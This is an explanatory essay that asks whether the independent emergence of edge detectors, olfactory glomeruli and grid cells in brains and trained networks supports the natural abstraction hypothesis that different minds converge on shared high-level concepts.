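# Whether Convergence in Neural Circuits Is Evidence for Shared High-Level Concepts

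## Low-level circuits, high-level concepts and the argument from one to the other

Neural circuits converge when similar structures form independently in separate nervous systems or artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network does some task well. Researchers have found several cases in which a trained network has parts that resemble parts of a brain, although nobody designed those parts. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take these resemblances as support for a larger idea, that very different minds will come to sort the world into the same objects, kinds and perhaps values. Whether the resemblances support this idea depends on why the structures converge and whether the same reason applies to concepts.

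The best-known low-level case is the edge detector, a neuron or artificial unit that responds most strongly to a boundary between light and dark at one particular angle. Neurons with a preferred angle occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques, according to a survey by Jan Kirchner reproduced in *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023). Networks trained on photographs develop similar units.

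The concept of a tree is much further removed from raw visual input. An oak, a palm and a bare sapling share no arrangement of edges, yet a child who has seen a few trees can recognize another. Something similar seems to happen in neural networks. Chan and colleagues mention some that formed an internal representation of trees while learning to generate images.

Circuit-level convergence means that independently formed systems arrive at similar low-level neural structures, such as wiring patterns or receptive fields (the sets of inputs to which individual neurons or units respond). Concept-level convergence means that they arrive at the same high-level categories, such as objects, agents or values. Circuit-level convergence can occur without concept-level convergence. For example, a fruit fly has neurons tuned to orientation but, as far as anyone knows, no concept of a tree.

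### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The larger idea has a name and a fairly exact form. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in this usage, is a small summary of a large system that keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

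- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that bears on anything far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: minds and machines of many different designs come to reason with these summaries, or with very similar ones.

A gear is an example of an abstractable system. It contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but a single number, its rotation angle, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

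*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) uses the physics of a gas in a box to explain why we should expect such summaries. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so detailed knowledge of them soon becomes useless. The observer can still use the quantities that collisions conserve, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on these quantities, because the limit comes from the gas. Chan and colleagues give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking the movement of each of the cat's hairs, since noise washes out those effects before they reach it, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal.

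Wentworth's interest in shared concepts is practical. People care about things like trees, cars and other people, and an AI system with the same concepts would be much easier to direct towards those things.

Chan and colleagues point out that discussions of the hypothesis often conflate two claims. The first, universality, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second is a mathematical account of those abstractions as functions of information that a system carries redundantly, in many places. They break universality into four subclaims.

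The first subclaim is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One observer of a gear may track its speed, another its temperature and a third its mass, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. The second is that the set of abstractions is roughly discrete. Otherwise, a system could just as well track a weighted mixture of speed and temperature, and small changes to the weights would produce an endless series of slightly different concepts, with no reason to prefer any of them. The third is that general-purpose systems can learn all the natural abstractions, even those they do not currently use. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but acquires one within minutes of the first snowfall. The fourth is that humans and machine-learning models are both among the systems for which all this holds.

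Edge detectors are consistent with the subclaim that different systems learn overlapping subsets of a common set. They lend little support to discreteness, since a population of edge detectors covers a continuous range of angles and sizes. A fly's visual neurons provide no evidence about whether general-purpose systems can learn any abstraction they encounter.

### Natural latents and the coin

The mathematical side of the hypothesis now uses natural latents. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as a doctor might use "infection" to explain a fever and a cough. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions for a latent variable Λ to be natural. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that an observer can see.

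Mediation requires that the parts be independent of each other once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that each part alone be enough to work out Λ. The approximate form requires H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i, where the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once Xᵢ is known, and ε is a small number. Together, the two conditions ensure that Λ contains everything the parts share (mediation) and nothing else (redundancy).

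Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If X₁ contains 350 heads, the natural estimate of the bias is 350/500 = 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02. X₂ gives an equally good estimate, and the two will nearly agree. Redundancy therefore holds approximately, because either half gives the bias to within about 0.02. While the bias is unknown, 350 heads in X₁ suggest a number near 350 in X₂. Mediation holds exactly, because X₁ adds no information about X₂ once the bias is known.

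Unlike the coin's bias, the outcome of a single flip can't be recovered from the other flips. An observer who has seen the other 999 can do no better than guess "heads" and be right 70% of the time, which leaves about 0.88 of a bit of uncertainty out of a possible 1. Any observer with limited memory who watches this coin therefore has good reason to remember its bias and forget individual flips.

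*Natural Latents: The Concepts* also gives a version of the example in which no natural latent exists. There are only three flips, and each flip is a part. The bias still mediates between them, but it cannot be determined from any single flip. No other variable works either, because a natural latent would have to be computable from the first flip. That flip is only one bit, so the latent would have to be equivalent to it, and the first flip's result cannot be determined from the other two. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on how much of the world each part contains.

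These variables are relevant to minds because of a theorem about translating between agents' latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, each of which satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so that variable must contain any information they share. Alice's variable can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable determines it. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as the latent variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each to be a function of Bob's in every case.

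The theorem allows for error. In one example, Wentworth and Lorell consider which face comes up most often in each of two batches of 1,000 coin flips. An observer who sees one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face.

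The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and if Bob's variable explains everything that links those parts. The theorem also covers only what Bob's model determines, which is weaker than showing what Bob actually thinks in terms of. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for the further claim that many minds will use natural latents. They suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and that a system that must cope with missing inputs will favour information it can recover from several inputs. The mathematics is also unfinished. In the post that announced the paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, they reported a proof that a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent always implies the stricter kind, then withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw.

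A bigger difficulty appears when the example is a dog instead of a coin, because strict redundancy fails at the level of atoms. As a reader commented on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, the state of one atom in a dog is equally consistent with a cat or an elephant. Only many atoms together reveal the dog. The reply conceded that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions and that the right one was still being studied. The essay avoids the problem for the general properties of dogs by treating large sets of dogs, say 1,000 at a time, as the parts. This works, but someone has to choose the parts. The theory is most secure for temperatures and biases, and much less secure for the everyday categories that concept-level convergence is about.

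### Variable, code and mechanism

Two systems can converge in at least three ways: in the variable they track, the code they use to represent it, and the mechanism they use to track it. Any of the three can converge while the others do not. For example, a spring-driven clock with hands and a quartz clock with digits both track the hour, but their codes and mechanisms differ. In the brain's navigation system, the variable is the animal's position, and the code is a hexagonal pattern of firing across the floor of a room. The mechanism may be an attractor, a set of activity patterns that a network with looping connections settles into and can use to hold a value.

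The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about variables. Wentworth writes in *The Plan* that the theory of natural latents has a lot to offer on the information that systems need to pass around, but much less on how they represent it. Circuit-level convergence, however, is usually convergence of codes or mechanisms. Two networks with the same hexagonal firing pattern do share a variable, position, but a researcher who trained both to navigate already knew they shared it.

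Whether networks appear to converge can also depend on the level at which they are described. Several groups have studied small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and have disagreed over whether the networks converge. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that circuits with different details carry out the same abstract procedure, and attributes much of the disagreement to researchers comparing the networks at different levels.

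Researchers who compare whole systems mostly rely on representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They usually show both systems the same stimuli, for instance 1,000 photographs, and record how every neuron or unit responds to each. This gives two tables with 1,000 rows, one per photograph. The columns don't correspond, because neuron 7 in a monkey has no counterpart in a network, so the methods rely on the matching rows. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes how differently a system responds to the two photographs in each pair, then correlates these distances across the two systems. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes a similar approach but uses similarities instead of distances. Other methods look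 for a transformation that maps one table onto the other. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), linear regression ignores any invertible linear change, while Procrustes analysis ignores only rotations and reflections.

These scores can be too high or too low. CKA may show a similarity that is not there when there are few stimuli relative to the number of units. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this bias among the measure's known faults. Conversely, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and match exactly, up to a linear map and a shift, while their raw CKA score falls towards zero.

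Even an accurate similarity score does not identify the mechanism behind the responses. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them they added a penalty that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly, and their RSA and CKA scores were statistically indistinguishable (CKA was 0.976 for both). But a measure of how the units divide up the work fell from 0.96 to 0.50. In the specialised networks, units that favoured the same digit connected preferentially with one another, and these networks did slightly worse on heavily blurred images (28% correct against 32%). The two kinds of network shared the same variable and nearly the same geometry of responses, but differed in their internal organisation.

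*Representation biases* (2025) cautions that a correlation between two systems' representations does not necessarily mean that the systems perform the same computation. It also describes a stricter standard that many neuroscientists use. Under this standard, a pattern of activity represents something if observers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if the pattern has the right effects, so that reactivating it produces the response even without the stimulus. This standard is more relevant to claims about concepts, because a concept is supposed to play a causal role in the system that has it.

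### The extrapolation argument

Writers seldom set out in full the inference from circuits to concepts, but its parts are easy to find. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes, in order to challenge it, a proposal that brains and artificial networks all converge on the same representational structures, whatever their architecture or training objective. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a well-known relative of that proposal for large AI models. Wentworth and Lorell cite the agreement between modern networks as evidence that convergence of internal concepts is largely the default. And Chan and colleagues place the orientation-tuned neurons of flies and macaques among the evidence on how natural abstractions are, with the reservation that such features vary a good deal between species. Put as an argument, it goes like this:

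1. Independently formed systems, including brains and trained networks, arrive at similar low-level neural structures.
2. They do so because of something in the world and the task, which makes one kind of solution much better than the alternatives.
3. The same cause operates at higher levels, on categories such as objects, agents and values. (This is the doubtful premise.)
4. Therefore independently formed systems will also arrive at the same high-level concepts.

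Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and it holds better in some cases than in others. Kirchner's survey includes a counterexample, the pinwheel-shaped arrangement of orientation-tuned neurons in the visual cortex, which some animals have and others lack. Convergence also has possible explanations other than the one in Premise 2. Two networks may have similar circuits because engineers gave them the same architecture, or because both learned from photographs that people took of things they find interesting. A brain and a network may look similar because a researcher tried many designs and reported the one that resembled the brain.

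The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The usual explanation of edge detectors appeals to the statistics of small image patches. Nearly every photograph contains edges, so a system that has to describe images economically can hardly avoid representing them. The concept of a tree is much less constrained. A forester, a botanist and a bird may have reason to draw the line between trees and shrubs in different places, and patch statistics give no reason to prefer one of these boundaries. Wentworth does propose a cause that would operate at the higher level, the loss of detail over distance. But the case for that cause rests on separate evidence, the argument from gases, and edge detectors in a fly's visual system add nothing to it.

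A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. The figures that follow are only illustrative. Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that concepts converge across minds. Suppose also that edge detectors would turn up in both brains and networks with probability 95% if concepts converge, and 90% if they do not, since the patch statistics would be there either way. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the edge detectors is

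0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The observation has moved the belief by about one percentage point. Now take a test on concepts themselves, perhaps whether two systems with different senses and different goals come to group objects in the same way, and suppose that a positive result has probability 80% if concepts converge and 30% if they do not. A positive result then gives

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 0.73

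The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities in each pair. A result that was almost certain on either view is at most weak evidence for one over the other, however striking it looks. The absence of edge detectors would have been more informative than their presence, since it would have lowered the belief to 33%.

A defender of the extrapolation could reply that low-level cases add up. Ten independent findings, each favouring shared concepts by 95 to 90, would raise the belief from 50% to about 63%. But the findings are hardly independent if the same pressure towards economical codes explains many of them. A better reply is that the figure of 90% is too high. If edge detectors and concepts had a common cause, a world without convergent concepts would probably lack that cause, so edge detectors would be less likely there. The dispute over the 90% figure is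 therefore the same as the dispute over premise 3, and only evidence about causes can settle it.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Another objection applies at every level, from edges to values. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* contends that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A system with unlimited memory can store a separate rule for every situation and may never need a summary.

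The essay uses a small game to argue that goals also affect which concepts a system forms. Players move a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square. Both see the same board and must keep their programs short. The essay predicts that A will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", B will form "rim" and "middle", and the two will have no concepts in common. The essay concludes that the hypothesis is close to trivial if it applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, because it then says little more than that identical systems have identical concepts.

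Wentworth replied in the comments on the essay. He agreed that the systems must live in mostly the same environment but rejected the other conditions. He argued that different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people had instruments to detect them. He wrote that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the system actually attains them. Such a system could in principle do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take enormous amounts of computation or data. A narrower agent will still use some subset of the natural abstractions, and the hypothesis predicts that the choice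 is from a discrete set rather than a continuum.

On this reading, the pixel game is not a counterexample, because it rewards one narrow skill. Another commenter added that the result would change if A and B played on the same board, since each would then need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. Both replies have some force, because they keep the hypothesis from being trivial by tying it to capable, general systems, and they make it clear what would count against it.

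Fruit flies and networks that only label photographs are narrow systems. Given the proviso about general capability, differences between their concepts and ours don't count against the claim that concepts are shared. For the same reason, the similar ways they detect edges are weak evidence of what general systems will share. A fair test would compare generally capable systems with different senses and goals, and would examine their categories directly.

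## Oriented receptive fields and olfactory glomeruli

Edge detectors in the visual system and glomeruli in the olfactory system both occur in distantly related animals, and both have emerged in artificial networks during training. A glomerulus is a cluster where the fibres of neurons carrying the same receptor type meet. Researchers know enough about what causes these two circuits to check whether the same causes could produce shared concepts.

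### Sparse coding and edge detectors

The receptive field of an edge detector usually resembles a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out after a cycle or two. Such a filter is localised, has a preferred angle and responds best to stripes of a certain width. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) investigated whether all three properties follow from sparse coding, the principle that a few active units should be enough to describe any given image.

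Their model describes a patch I of a photograph as a weighted sum of small template images φᵢ:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The templates stay the same from patch to patch, while the coefficients aᵢ change. The model learns its templates by minimising a cost with two parts:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second penalises activity that is spread over many coefficients. λ sets the balance between the two, and σ is a scaling constant. One version of the penalty is S(x) = log(1 + x²). Suppose σ is 1 and two coefficients have squares that add up to 1. If one square is 1 and the other is 0, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. If each is 0.5, the penalty is 2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.81. When two descriptions fit the patch equally well, the one with a single active template therefore has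 the lower total.

Learning alternates between two steps. The model first holds the templates fixed and finds the best coefficients for each patch. It then adjusts the templates slightly to lower the average cost over many patches. Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random templates on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations the templates settled, and the vast majority were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the corresponding cells in the visual cortex.

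Principal components analysis, an older method that looks for templates with uncorrelated coefficients, produced nothing like the receptive fields of the cortex. Its templates look the same whether the input is photographs or noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The method misses edges because an edge is an alignment of many pixels, which correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture.

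Olshausen and Field also ran their model on artificial images. It produced single-pixel templates from images made of a few scattered pixels, full-frame stripes from images made of a few full-frame stripe patterns, and Gabor filters from images made of a few Gabor patches. The procedure therefore finds whatever sparse components the images contain and has no built-in preference for edges.

The Gabor images contained no objects, so edge detectors can form without objects. This supports a high value for the disputed probability in the earlier calculation, that edge detectors would appear even if concepts did not converge. In real photographs, many edges mark the outlines of objects, but a filter can respond to an edge without representing the object.

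Similar filters appear in networks that are not explicitly trained to be sparse. AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, was trained only to label photographs, yet its first layer contains Gabor-like filters. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) tracked the responses of these filters during training. As rough Gabor filters emerged, the responses became increasingly heavy-tailed, with most values near zero and a few very large ones. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components without labels, yields similar filters. How ordinary training produces them is still an open question.

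Training on images does not always produce edge detectors. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared an untrained network with small networks trained under four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images. The first-layer filters in all five networks were patches of contrasting colour. The network with standard training scored 1.99 on a measure of how Gabor-like its filters were, and the untrained network scored 1.73, a small difference given standard deviations of about 0.5. The untrained network also matched human activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, slightly better than the network with standard training did. A high similarity score with V1 is therefore poor evidence that a network has edge detectors.

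### The Fourier-feature theorem

A different explanation starts from symmetry. A symmetry group is a set of changes that one can combine and undo, such as turning a clock face by whole hours. A network is invariant to the group if none of these changes affects its output. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that, under certain conditions, an invariant network must have weights shaped like waves, called the group's Fourier features. On the clock face, these are the waves that complete a whole number of cycles in twelve hours.

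The reasoning is easiest to follow for a ring of d inputs and a single unit with weights W and output |Wx|².

1. Shifting the input one place around the ring has the same effect as shifting the weights one place the other way. If the unit is invariant, the shifted weights must therefore compute the same function as the original ones.
2. For a unit of this kind, two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a constant factor u of size 1. Shifting the weights one place therefore multiplies all of them by u.
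3. After d shifts the weights are back where they started, so uᵈ = 1. The weights must then go around a circle in equal steps, which makes them a wave with a whole number of cycles.

With four inputs, one solution is W = (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1. The input (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 3 + i, and the shifted input (0, 3, 1, 0) gives −1 + 3i. Both have a squared size of 10. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) instead give squared sizes of 16 and 9.

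The theorem assumes that the group is finite and that the weights are complex numbers, whereas most networks use real ones. It also assumes the property in step 2, or its equivalent for more complicated groups. Obtaining the full set of waves also requires orthonormal weights, which prevent units from duplicating one another. Marchetti and colleagues wrote both invariance and orthonormality into the training objective, and the trained networks recovered the structure of several small groups. The theorem describes what an invariant network must look like, but it does not explain why a network would become invariant.

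The theory does not cover edge detectors either. A Fourier wave extends over the whole input, while a Gabor filter occupies one small region, and Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the theory would have to be extended to cover localised features. Sparse coding therefore remains the better explanation for edge detectors.

Symmetry also does little to define concepts. Trees and shrubs both stay in their categories when the camera moves, so invariance to camera movement does not determine where one category ends and the other begins.

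### Glomeruli in a trained network

In a fruit fly, each olfactory receptor neuron typically carries one of about 50 receptor types. All neurons with the same receptor type send their fibres to the same glomerulus, and most projection neurons collect signals from a single glomerulus. The projection neurons connect to a much larger population of Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from an apparently random handful of them. Mice have a similar layout with about 1,000 receptor types, although their receptors come from different gene families and their circuits develop differently.

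Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, tested whether training alone would produce this layout. Each artificial odour was a list of 50 numbers, one for each receptor type, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They generated 200 prototype odours in the same way and randomly assigned two to each of 100 classes. An odour's correct class was that of its nearest prototype. The training set contained a million odours, and the test set contained 8,192 new ones.

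The network had 50 receptor types, 500 receptor neurons, 50 projection neurons, 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 outputs. Before training, each unit connected to every unit in the next layer with random strengths. After training, the network classified about 75% of odours correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Each receptor neuron now carried essentially one receptor type, and each projection neuron kept about ten strong inputs, all from receptor neurons of the same type.

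Wang and colleagues measured this with a "GloScore", (s₁ − s₂)/(s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of a projection neuron's two strongest receptor inputs. For example, strengths of 4.0 and 0.2 give a score of 0.90. The network's score rose from near 0 to close to 1. Kenyon cells began with 50 inputs each and ended with 3 to 7 on average, compared with about 6 in the fly. Their inputs were no more structured than randomly shuffled inputs.

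Wang and colleagues built several features into the network or the task:

- The size of each layer was fixed, with exactly as many projection neurons as receptor types.
- Connections from the receptors through to the Kenyon cells could not be negative.
- A normalisation step kept projection neurons from being silent, or active, for every odour.
- Each class had two prototypes, because a network can solve the one-prototype version without the intermediate layers.

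The layer sizes were not essential. In another experiment, a network with 2,500 units could use any number of them at each processing step. Activity passed from 500 input units to about 50 units and then spread to nearly all 2,500, much as in the fly. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 67%.

When Wang and colleagues lifted the ban on negative connections onto projection neurons, the glomeruli disappeared but accuracy stayed the same. Glomeruli therefore result from the task combined with a restriction on the wiring, and classifying odours does not by itself require them.

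Wang and colleagues' explanation is based on correlation. Take two independent receptor signals, R₁ and R₂, with equal variance. If one projection neuron computes R₁ + 0.5R₂ and another computes 0.5R₁ + R₂, their outputs have a correlation of 0.8. Without negative weights, every receptor that two projection neurons share adds to their correlation, and nothing can cancel it. Fifty projection neurons can then be uncorrelated only if each takes a different receptor. Negative weights allow other solutions. For example, R₁ + R₂ and R₁ − R₂ are uncorrelated even though both mix the two signals. Uncorrelated projection neurons are useful because they let the Kenyon cells represent odours in a more varied way.

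Glomeruli formed in this experiment even though the classes were arbitrary pairs of random prototypes and nothing in the artificial odours corresponded to a fruit or a predator. Since glomeruli can arise without natural categories to discover, their presence in flies and mice is little evidence that different minds will find the same categories in the real world.

### Later work on smell

In *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2026) obtained much the same layout without any classification task by maximising mutual information, which measures how much the circuit's activity reduces uncertainty about the odour. Their artificial odours were more realistic mixtures of a few molecules, with some molecules common and most rare. They optimised the receptors' sensitivities first, then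 the choice of receptors in each neuron, and finally the connections to glomeruli. Most receptors came to respond to many kinds of molecule. Neurons tended to specialise in one receptor type, and each glomerulus collected signals from neurons of one type.

Fernández del Castillo and colleagues object that the independent, uniform receptor activity in Wang and colleagues' 2021 study differs substantially from measurements in fly larvae. This objection affects the explanation more than the result, because Wang and colleagues found that their results also held when receptor activities were correlated. To explain glomeruli, Fernández del Castillo and colleagues emphasise averaging. If ten neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has only about a third as much noise as one neuron. Wang and colleagues argue that noise cannot be the whole explanation, and their model's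 receptor neurons had none by default. But both models rule out negative connections to the glomerular layer.

The rule of one receptor type per neuron has exceptions. Herre, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Non-canonical odor coding in the mosquito*, found that mosquito olfactory neurons express several types, and that this affects their responses to odours. *When non-canonical olfaction is optimal* argues that mixing receptor types is beneficial when the sources that matter to an animal emit correlated molecules and irrelevant sources add molecules of their own. In the model of Fernández del Castillo and colleagues, the odour environment matters less than the receptors, and mixing does little harm when receptors have very similar sensitivities. On either account, having one type per neuron is a good solution only under certain conditions, which some animals may not meet.

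### Are these codes natural abstractions?

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It satisfies redundancy because widely separated chunks of the gas all have the same temperature. It satisfies mediation because an observer who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of another.

An edge fails the redundancy condition when the parts are separate regions of a photograph. If a vertical edge appears at a given point in 10% of photographs, an observer who has not looked there has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, and seeing a patch from the far corner removes almost none of that uncertainty. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) describes it as reasonable to treat edge patterns as independent when they are far enough apart. If the parts are instead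 thin slices across a single edge, each slice roughly indicates where the edge lies, so the edge is approximately a natural latent, but only over the few pixels beside it.

Sparse coding reduces redundancy. Olshausen and Field wanted the coefficients to be as independent as possible. If they were completely independent, the only natural latent over them would be a constant, since nothing that varies can be recovered from each of two independent quantities. Real images leave some dependence between coefficients, for instance along the outline of an object, and concepts of objects would have to come from this dependence. Olshausen and Field ended their paper by asking whether it could explain the more complex responses of later visual neurons.

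A glomerulus meets both conditions, at least approximately, if the parts are the neurons that feed it. Each neuron gives an estimate of the same receptor's response, with independent noise. But this redundancy exists because the animal has many copies of one sensor, not because of a fact about the outside world. In the 2021 model, the other 49 receptor types carry no information about the response.

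The glomeruli of flies and mice need not respond to the same molecules, because the two animals' receptors evolved separately. The convergence in wiring therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuits represent the same variables. Researchers also have no agreed scheme for organising the variables of smell. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* contrasts this with vision, where Gabor filters provide such a scheme.

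Early sensory coding also differs from abstraction in that it benefits from keeping as much detail as possible, whereas abstraction discards most of it. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues defend information maximisation as a plausible goal only up to the glomeruli. Later brain areas can use only the information that passes through that layer, and which information is relevant depends on the task. Their explanation of glomeruli therefore does not support premise 3, that the same cause operates at higher levels.

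### Shared codes as raw material

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that sensory codes matter for concepts. Edge detectors may be the shared material from which different minds build the same abstractions, even if they aren't abstractions themselves. The visual system seems to build in this way. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) recounts that studies of mammals found Gabor-like filters at the low levels, while neurons higher up responded to more specific patterns and were less sensitive to where those patterns appeared.

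Simple filters also recur deep inside some artificial networks. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines networks that filter each channel of an image separately and then mix the channels. Earlier researchers had grouped millions of these filters, from all layers, into a few classes that resemble blurs and basic edge detectors. But when a network mixes the channels, it could combine the same few filters into many different categories.

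The main weakness of the argument from shared material is that sharing templates does not rule out any concept. The templates that Olshausen and Field found form a complete code, so they can describe any image patch, and any category that can be defined in pixels can also be defined in templates. A shared code may still make some concepts easier to learn than others, and two learners with the same code and limited capacity may settle on the same easy categories. But that also depends on what each learner needs to predict or do, which can't be inferred from their edge detectors.

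The olfactory networks show how flexible a shared code can be. Wang and colleagues trained a network, then let only the connections from Kenyon cells to outputs change. With 16 examples of each class, the network learned new, arbitrary odour categories with up to 80% accuracy. Its general-purpose wiring made these categories learnable without favouring natural ones.

Evidence from real flies supports the argument better. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* compared odour responses at successive stages of the fly's olfactory system. In the receptor neurons, the relationships between odours mostly followed chemical similarity. In the mushroom body, where the Kenyon cells are, they corresponded more closely to how odours are distributed across natural sources. This pattern differed significantly from what random wiring would produce, so random-looking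 connections like those in the artificial network don't fully explain it.

An odour source such as a ripe fruit is a much more promising natural latent than a glomerulus. Several of its molecules can each indicate its presence, and the fruit explains why they occur together. The artificial odours of the 2021 study had no sources, so its networks could not learn to represent them. But grouping odours by source appears to result from the way molecules occur together in the world, which is not the cause of glomeruli. The flies also share receptors and much of their way of life, so stronger evidence of concept-level convergence would come from an animal with different receptors and a different diet that still grouped odours by the same sources.

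## Grid cells and the networks that track position

Grid cells are several processing steps further from the sense organs than edge detectors and glomeruli. They lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain, and respond to the animal's own position, which no single sense provides. A rat that wanders through a dark room can still head straight back to its starting point because it keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. There is good evidence that grid cells take part in this calculation. The nearby hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires in one spot or a few scattered spots in a room.

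From 2018 onwards, several groups reported that artificial networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells, but later work showed that the grid pattern depends heavily on the researchers' choices. If brains and networks had arrived at such an odd pattern independently, it would be an impressive case of circuit-level convergence.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four properties that an explanation of grid cells should cover:

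- Hexagonal firing: each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a lattice in which every firing spot has six equally distant neighbours.
- Translated copies: grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated, and together they cover the whole floor.
- Several modules: a rodent has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.
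- Joint tuning to grid and heading: other cells, called conjunctive cells, fire only when the animal is at a point on the lattice and also facing a particular way.

### From a ring to a sheet

The leading account of how grid cells work began as a model of the sense of direction. The model consists of a ring of neurons, one for each direction an animal can face.

1. Each neuron excites its close neighbours and inhibits neurons further round the ring. Activity gathers into a single bump, and the bump's location on the ring represents the animal's heading. The bump stays put while the animal keeps still, so the ring is an attractor that holds a value.
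2. Two more sets of neurons copy the bump. One set becomes more active during left turns and the other during right turns.
3. Both sets connect back to the ring, but one step off. The left-turn neurons excite the ring slightly to the left of the bump, and the right-turn neurons slightly to the right.
4. When the animal isn't turning, the two pushes cancel. When it turns left, the left-turn neurons win and the bump moves left.

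Theorists proposed this circuit in the 1990s, and experimenters later confirmed it in the fruit fly.

To track position on a floor, the model needs a sheet of neurons and a shifted set of connections for each direction of travel. A finite sheet has edges, but an animal can keep walking, so the model joins opposite edges and a bump leaving on the right comes back on the left. As the animal walks in a straight line, the bump returns to the same neuron at regular intervals, making that neuron fire at regularly spaced places. A model of this kind predicted square lattices before anyone had discovered grid cells, and later versions produce hexagonal ones.

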